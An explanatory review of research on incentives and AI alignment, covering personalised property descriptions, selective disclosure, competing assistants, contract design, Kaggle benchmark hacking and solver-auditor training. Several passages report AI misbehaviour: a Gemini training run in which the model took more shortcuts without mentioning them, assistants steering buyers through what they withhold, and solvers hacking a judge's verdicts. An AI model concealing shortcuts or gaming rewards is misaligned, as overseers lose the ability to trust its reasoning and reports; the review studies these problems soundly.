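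To learn a buyer's preferences, the website collects priorities such as price and location, then has the buyer rate five listings and explain the ratings. A language model infers which features the buyer probably cares about, and the buyer scores each from 1 to 5. These scores have little direct effect on which features the system selects, since the top score raises a feature's rating by only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the preferences also go into the prompt and can show up in the text, as in one description that called a flat "perfectly situated for a single mother seeking convenience and safety".

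About 100 Prolific participants who lived in Illinois and knew the Chicago housing market each compared ten pairs of home descriptions. They saw pictures and basic facts about the home but did not know who or what had written the descriptions. They preferred the system's descriptions to those by professional realtors 70 percent of the time. On the Elo scale, used to rate chess players, the system scored 1318, plain GPT-4o 1052 and the realtors 947. By the paper's formula, the system's 371-point lead over the realtors corresponds to a win rate of about 89 percent, so the 70 percent from direct comparison is the more cautious figure. A version without personalisation scored 1151, so personalisation does not account for the whole lead over the realtors.

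In a separate test, the full system also beat realtors' texts that GPT-4o had polished, so better prose does not explain its advantage either. It won 254 comparisons, lost 51 and tied 31, an 83.3 percent win rate excluding ties. However, the polished texts did not use buyers' preferences, so this test does not show how much of the advantage came from tailoring.

For the fact check, GPT-4o compared each text with the listing data. Some details, such as the number of bathrooms, had to be exact, while others, such as the address, could be roughly right. Three graduate students repeated the check and found the system more accurate than the realtors on the exact details and about equal on the others. Some of the realtors' errors were only vague wording, such as "nearly 2,000" square feet for 1,828, which Wu and colleagues concede may not count as false.

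### Whose interests the text serves

Wu and colleagues use "align" to mean fitting a text to the buyer's preferences. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which includes the study as a chapter, uses the word in a similar way when it presents the system as a solution to "the alignment-hallucination trade-off". This meaning is much narrower than acting in the buyer's interests, because a text can match a buyer's tastes and get every number right while leaving out the noise from the road.

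The fact check covers only what is in the listing data. One sample text includes claims that the flat has "strong investment potential" and "ensures financial peace of mind", which a list of rooms and fees cannot confirm. For a $110,000 flat, the system generated text emphasizing security and a gated courtyard, wording that Wu and colleagues describe as "aimed at eliminating buyer insecurity regarding the environment". This is useful information if the area is safe, but otherwise the reassurance helps only the seller.

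Tailored descriptions could help buyers find the features they care about sooner. But the study measured which description people preferred, not whether they visited the home, bought it or were glad they had. An adviser working for the buyer would sometimes write a description that made the buyer less interested, and that description would probably lose in this test.

Honesty, a common goal in alignment research, does not fully solve the problem. A narrow honesty rule forbids a model from saying what it believes is false, and a broader one also forbids it from creating false beliefs. The assistant in the buying example can follow both rules. Suppose it tells buyers "this matches most of your preferences", and the seller has set the threshold for "most" so that the sentence is true for every buyer the product suits and for three sevenths of the rest. The assistant says this only when it is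 true, and buyers who know the threshold correctly conclude that they have an even chance of a fit. But the assistant has withheld what they most wanted to know, which is whether the product suits them. A misleading slogan may also contain no false statement, but it breaks the broader rule because it leaves people with a false belief. A rule against both the slogan and the assistant's recommendation would also have to require the model to volunteer what the user would want to know.

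*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) argues that models can steer decisions through what they reveal, without deception. Cheng and You had models argue for claims from debate collections, with another language model as the audience. Stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 were more persuasive, and reinforcement learning made a Llama model with 3 billion parameters about as persuasive as much larger ones. The reward counted only how far the audience's decision moved in the sender's favour. A company that trained an assistant with sales as the reward could therefore end up with something like the 60 percent rule without anyone designing it.

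### Competition between assistants

Users can also consult more than one assistant. Collina and colleagues ask whether several misaligned models can together do as much for a user as one that is perfectly aligned. Their main assumption is that some weighted average of the providers' goals comes close to the user's. In symbols, there are non-negative weights wᵢ that add up to 1 and a constant c such that

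|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action a and every state of the world y, where u is the user's utility and Uᵢ is provider i's. Geometrically, the user's utility lies in or near the convex hull of the providers' utilities, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

In their example, a doctor consults models sponsored by drug companies. Each model favours good treatment but also its sponsor's drugs. If every relevant company takes part, the biases cancel out in the average, leaving the doctor's own goal.

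They prove that in any equilibrium, meaning that no provider would gain by changing its model alone, the user's utility is within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned model would provide. If one provider switched to the conversation that is best for the user, the user would do at least as well as with an aligned model. In equilibrium no provider would gain from this switch, so the weighted average of the providers' utilities must already be at least as high as it would be afterwards. That average is within ε of the user's utility both before and after the switch, which gives the 2ε bound.

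The argument requires the switch to have the same effect whichever provider makes it. This holds if an aligned model could lead the user to the best action, or if the user evaluates all the providers and then deals only with the best one.

To test the assumption, Collina and colleagues gave a model 100 variants of a prompt and looked for the weighted average of the answers that best matched a target. On 1,000 ethical scenarios, the best weighted average had about 52 percent less squared error than the best single variant. On film ratings, the reduction was 71 percent. An unweighted average did badly, and on the film ratings it was worse than the best single variant. The target for the films was people's average rating, but for the ethical scenarios it was the same model's answers to the original prompt. The tests also measured average error, whereas the theorem requires the match to hold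 for every action and state.

The assumption can fail when the providers share a bias. Suppose every model's owner earns an extra b whenever the doctor prescribes any drug. Every weighted average then contains the same bias, so ε is b/2 however many providers there are, and the theorem allows a loss as large as b. The same is true in the buying example if every assistant earns a commission on the sale. One assistant could use the 60 percent rule while the others stayed silent, and none would gain by changing. The assumption also fails if no provider cares about the user's outcome, since an average of the companies' interests in their own sales does not include the patient's health.

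Collina and colleagues suggest that the assumption could also hold when developers all aim at the user's goals and miss in different directions. But models trained on similar data and similar human ratings may well miss in the same direction. The user also has to know how each model behaves, or at least which one gives the best results. A home buyer has little chance to find out, because they may buy only a few homes in a lifetime.

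## Contracts, hidden effort and benchmark hacking, 2024 to 2026

A home buyer who cannot tell whether an adviser is any good could sign a contract that pays only for good results. But the principal then pays more than the work costs the agent. In the careful-or-careless example, the principal pays 2.25 on average for work that costs the agent 1. Xu's contract papers add complications that real employers and platforms face, such as jobs with many steps and agents who do not disclose their costs.

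### Longer jobs and unfamiliar agents

In *Contractual Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) study a principal and an agent who interact over many steps. In one example, a platform wants to learn which content earns money but has to leave the choice of content to creators. The learning system is therefore the principal and a person is the agent, whereas in alignment the developer would be the principal and the AI system the agent.

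At each step, the agent chooses an action and bears its cost. The action changes the odds of what happens next. The principal pays based on the outcome and learns which action the agent took only after paying. The agent plans ahead, so it may accept a loss now to reach a position that pays better later.

Planning can work in the principal's favour. Suppose the careful-or-careless job has a second round if the first succeeds, and the principal will pay for care again. The agent expects to keep 1.25 in that round, so success in the first round is worth t + 1.25 to it instead of t. It takes care if

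0.9(t + 1.25) − 1 ≥ 0.5(t + 1.25), that is, if t ≥ 1.25,

which is half the payment needed in a one-off job.

Wu and colleagues prove that the principal can find the best contract efficiently by working backwards from the last step. For each situation and action, the principal calculates the smallest payments that would make the agent choose that action, counting what the agent expects to earn later. It then picks the action that leaves it best off. A principal that starts out ignorant has to learn by trial. If it knows the agent's costs, its total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly like √T. If it doesn't, the general guarantee, for one-step jobs, is a weaker T^(2/3), which over 10,000 rounds is more than four times √T.

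Designing a contract is harder still if agents differ in ways that the principal can't see. In the general version, each type of agent has its own cost and its own odds of success for every action. In a much simpler version, types differ only in their cost per unit of effort. Castiglioni, Chen and colleagues (2024), including Xu, prove in *A Reduction from Multi-Parameter to Single-Parameter Bayesian Contract Design* that an efficient method for the simpler version would also solve the general one. For auctions, by contrast, the simpler version is usually far easier to solve. Their proof puts the actions of all the types into one shared list and scales the costs and probabilities by powers of two, so that each type has little to gain from another type's actions.

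This is bad news, because other researchers had already shown that the general problem is hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee the principal any fixed fraction of the profit from the best menu with one contract per type. Such a menu can also earn more than a single contract for everyone, by a factor that grows with the number of actions. These are worst-case results, and a particular principal may still find a good contract easily. Castiglioni and colleagues name AI alignment as one application of contract design but do not pursue it.

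### Choosing what the principal sees

So far, what the principal can observe about the agent's work has been fixed. In *Information Design in the Principal-Agent Problem*, which Xu co-wrote with Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, a regulator chooses it. The principal sees a signal about the agent's action, never the outcome itself, and bases payments on that signal. If the regulator can choose any signal, it can bring about any action whose welfare (its value minus its cost) is at least that of the agent's least costly action.

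A more realistic signal shows the agent's effort only approximately. Suppose the agent has five levels of effort, with welfare 1, 3, 5, 4 and 2. If the principal sees the level exactly, only the level with welfare 5 can result. If the signal can be off by k levels, the paper's rule is that a level can result if and only if its welfare is at least the lowest welfare in every run of 2k + 1 neighbouring levels. With an error of one level, the runs of three have lowest values of 1, 3 and 2, so the levels with welfare 3 and 4 also become possible. Poorer information makes worse outcomes possible, but the loss grows gradually with the error.

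### Contestants who work on the score

A benchmark is also a signal of this kind, because it shows a model's score but not what its makers did to get it. In 2026, Xu and two co-authors studied this problem in machine-learning contests such as those on Kaggle, where people compete for cash by building the model that predicts best on hidden test data.

Contestants can put in two sorts of effort. Creative effort means thinking about the problem, as when one team set out to recognise drivers from their car trips and broke each trip down into turns and the distances between them. Mechanistic effort means running standard tools and trying one setting after another. A contestant of ability θ who puts in creative effort a and mechanistic effort b gets an expected score of

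ν(a, θ) + ξ(b),

so ability makes creative effort more productive and has no effect on mechanistic effort. The cost depends on the total, a + b. Besides the prizes, contestants value the score itself, for example because it impresses employers.

The original version of the paper defines benchmark hacking as putting in more mechanistic effort, but no more creative effort, than a contestant would without prizes. Xu and co-authors prove that the contest has an equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy and more able contestants build models at least as good as those of less able ones. They also prove that contestants below a certain level of ability hack.

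A made-up example shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose creative effort a and mechanistic effort b produce a score of θ ln(1 + a) + ln(1 + b) at a cost of (a + b)²/4, and prizes triple the value of each extra point. (In a real contest, this factor would depend on the rivals.) A contestant who does only mechanistic work chooses b = 1 without prizes and b = 2 with them, because the marginal benefit of effort equals its marginal cost at those levels. At b = 2, a little more mechanistic effort raises the score at a rate of 1/3, while the first bit of creative effort raises it at a rate of θ. Contestants with θ below 1/3 therefore double their mechanistic effort and do no creative work. Without prizes, the cut-off for creative work is 1/2, so a contestant with θ = 0.4 does some creative work only because of the contest. With θ = 1, prizes raise each kind of effort from 0.62 to 1.30.

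The hackers in this model would not have done creative work even without a prize, so nobody abandons it to win one. Their mechanistic effort is not cheating either, because it improves expected performance on unseen data. This definition is therefore quite different from the usual meaning of reward hacking, in which the score goes up but the intended task does not get done.

### Why bigger prizes at the top help

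If the prizes in the example multiplied the value of each point of score by six instead of three, hackers would raise their mechanistic effort from 2 to 3, and its return would fall from 1/3 to 1/4. Creative work would then be worth starting at an ability of 1/4. Stronger prizes therefore turn some hackers into creators, because the extra mechanistic effort uses up the easy gains, but those who still hack do more of it.

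In the general theorem, one list of prizes is more "skewed" than another if the gap between each rank and the next is at least as large. For example, prizes of 6, 4, 3 and 0 are more skewed than 6, 5, 4 and 3. Xu and co-authors prove that under more skewed prizes, every type of contestant builds a model at least as good and fewer types hack. The organiser should also pay nothing for last place. The theorem does not settle how to divide a fixed prize fund, so it does not imply that the winner should take everything. If two different lists have the same total and pay nothing for last place, neither is more skewed than the other, because widening one gap without narrowing another takes more money.

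The latest version of the paper renames benchmark hacking "performance manipulation" and applies the idea to hiring and other tests of skill. It also adds a result about AI, which makes mechanistic work easier. If AI made mechanistic effort five times as productive in the example, the ability needed for creative work would rise from 1/3 to 5/6. Once AI is capable enough, creative effort stops being worthwhile for anyone, all contestants perform equally well on average, and the ranking no longer reflects ability. The paper recommends setting tasks with a large creative component and keeping rewards skewed.

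### What the Kaggle data show

Xu and co-authors could not observe effort directly, so for the first version they tracked how each contestant's scores changed from one submission to the next in 26 Kaggle contests held between 2010 and 2020. They assumed that creative work produces steady improvement and mechanistic work produces ups and downs. Contestants with better reputations on the site improved more steadily.

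The first version also reported that larger and more concentrated prizes were associated with better models, but this evidence is weak. A contest counted as skewed if it had at most three prizes, and skew was estimated to raise scores by more than 36 percentage points, in contests where scores typically lay between 60 and 95 percent. Because all contestants in a contest face the same prizes and the regression allows each contest its own average, it can show at most whether prizes affect some contestants more than others. The latest version leaves prizes out of its main regressions.

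They now measure effort from the code that contestants shared. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, labelled each technique as creative or mechanistic, and the larger GPT-4.1 rechecked the ones labelled creative. The two labels matched for only 63.2 percent of those techniques, and GPT-4.1's label was used where they differed. The 1,355 entries averaged 13.19 mechanistic techniques and 0.94 creative ones.

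Within the same contest, experts scored 3.6 percentage points higher than others and used 0.41 more creative techniques, but about the same number of mechanistic ones. Each creative technique was associated with a score 0.86 points higher for non-experts and 1.30 points higher for experts, though the difference between the groups is significant only at the 10 percent level. The corresponding figure for each mechanistic technique was about 0.05 points. These results fit the assumption that creative work rewards ability. They don't establish that prizes cause hacking, because they don't show what the same people would have done without prizes.

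### From contestants to models in training

Applying this to an AI system in training is an analogy. Contestants are people who get tired and have careers to think about. A model in training has no obvious equivalent of the burden of effort, since training makes whatever behaviour earned a high reward more likely. The ability threshold may not carry over either, because a more capable model might be better at finding loopholes.

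In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, while the share of shortcuts taken without mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

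The contest model explains only part of this. It predicts that stronger rewards will produce more of whatever raises the score with the least effort, such as leaving out a sentence. But it can't account for concealment, because effort in a contest can only improve the entry. The basic theory of moral hazard fits better, because the penalty fell on mentioning a shortcut, so a model could avoid the penalty and still take the shortcut. In the work by Babichenko and colleagues, the accuracy of the principal's signal does not depend on what the principal pays for. At Google, attaching a penalty to the signal made it less accurate, so developers may learn more from a model's reasoning if they don't reward or punish it.

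### Rewarding a solver and an auditor

Other researchers have applied incentives to alignment more directly. A 2024 roadmap from Peking University proposed incentive compatibility as a goal for alignment research. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply a version of this idea to training. They start from Gary Becker's 1968 economic theory of crime, in which a rational offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of getting caught and the punishment. In their set-up, one model, the solver, answers questions, and another, the auditor, decides whether to check each answer. They say that training gives a model an "incentive" for a behaviour if it makes that behaviour more likely, so the model need not think about rewards.

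Suppose a bad answer brings the solver an extra gain of 1, for instance because earlier training favoured plausible guesses, and getting caught costs it 4. The solver is indifferent between good and bad answers if the auditor checks a quarter of the time. Suppose also that a check costs the auditor 1, catching a bad answer earns it 5, and checking a good answer costs it a further 3. If a share p of answers are good, the auditor is indifferent when

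5(1 − p) − 3p = 1, that is, when p = 1/2.

These two rates form the game's only equilibrium. Doubling the solver's penalty to 8 halves the rate of checking, to one in eight, but half the answers are still bad, because the auditor checks less as soon as the solver improves. Raising the auditor's reward for catching a bad answer from 5 to 13 increases the share of good answers to three quarters. So to make the solver behave better, the designer has to change the auditor's rewards.

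In training, the two models may never settle at this equilibrium, and the designer would prefer something better anyway, with good answers and little checking. Agarwal and colleagues therefore keep changing the rewards. They train both models for a while under one set of rewards, pause to measure the results, and let an algorithm choose the next set, balancing new options against ones that have worked. The measure of success depends on what both models did. In a toy version, the values were:

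| Joint outcome | Value to the designer |
| --- | --- |
| Correct answer, not flagged | 1.0 |
| Wrong answer, flagged | 0.5 |
| Solver declines to answer | 0.1 |
| Correct answer, flagged | −0.3 |
| Wrong answer, not flagged | −1.0 |

In the paper, the order of these values matters more than their size. Oddly, the order ranks a wrong answer that the auditor catches above an honest refusal. If the auditor catches more than about 73 percent of errors, the designer does better on average with a solver that always answers wrongly than with one that admits it doesn't know.

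In the main experiment, which used the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, a solver agent wrote code and an auditor agent checked it. The method cut hallucinations (plausible but wrong output) by 52 percent compared with the best alternatives tested. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, it cut them by 32 percent compared with a fixed right-or-wrong reward. A solver trained alone ended up declining to answer nearly everything, and adding the auditor prevented this.

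### Behaviour that nobody checks

All these schemes can reward or punish only what somebody observes, and a model that behaves well only because it is checked may behave differently when it isn't. Programming is a favourable test case because running the code usually shows whether it works.

Agarwal and colleagues answer that the auditor can pass hard cases to a more thorough procedure, such as a debate between AI systems in front of a judge. They accept that its verdicts would contain errors, and their analysis covers noisy cases. Random errors weaken the incentives but don't reverse them. Systematic errors are more dangerous because a solver could learn which bad arguments the judge tends to believe and use them to hack the verdict, as it might hack any other score.

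Another approach is to train a model so that its good behaviour carries over to situations nobody scored. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test built from fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but the improvement did not show up in separate audits, which is close to benchmark hacking in the ordinary sense.

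The advice experiment is evidence against the idea that training can affect only the behaviour it scores. Incentives are still relevant, because the developers had to decide which advice to train on and relied on tests and audits to check whether the training had affected other behaviour.
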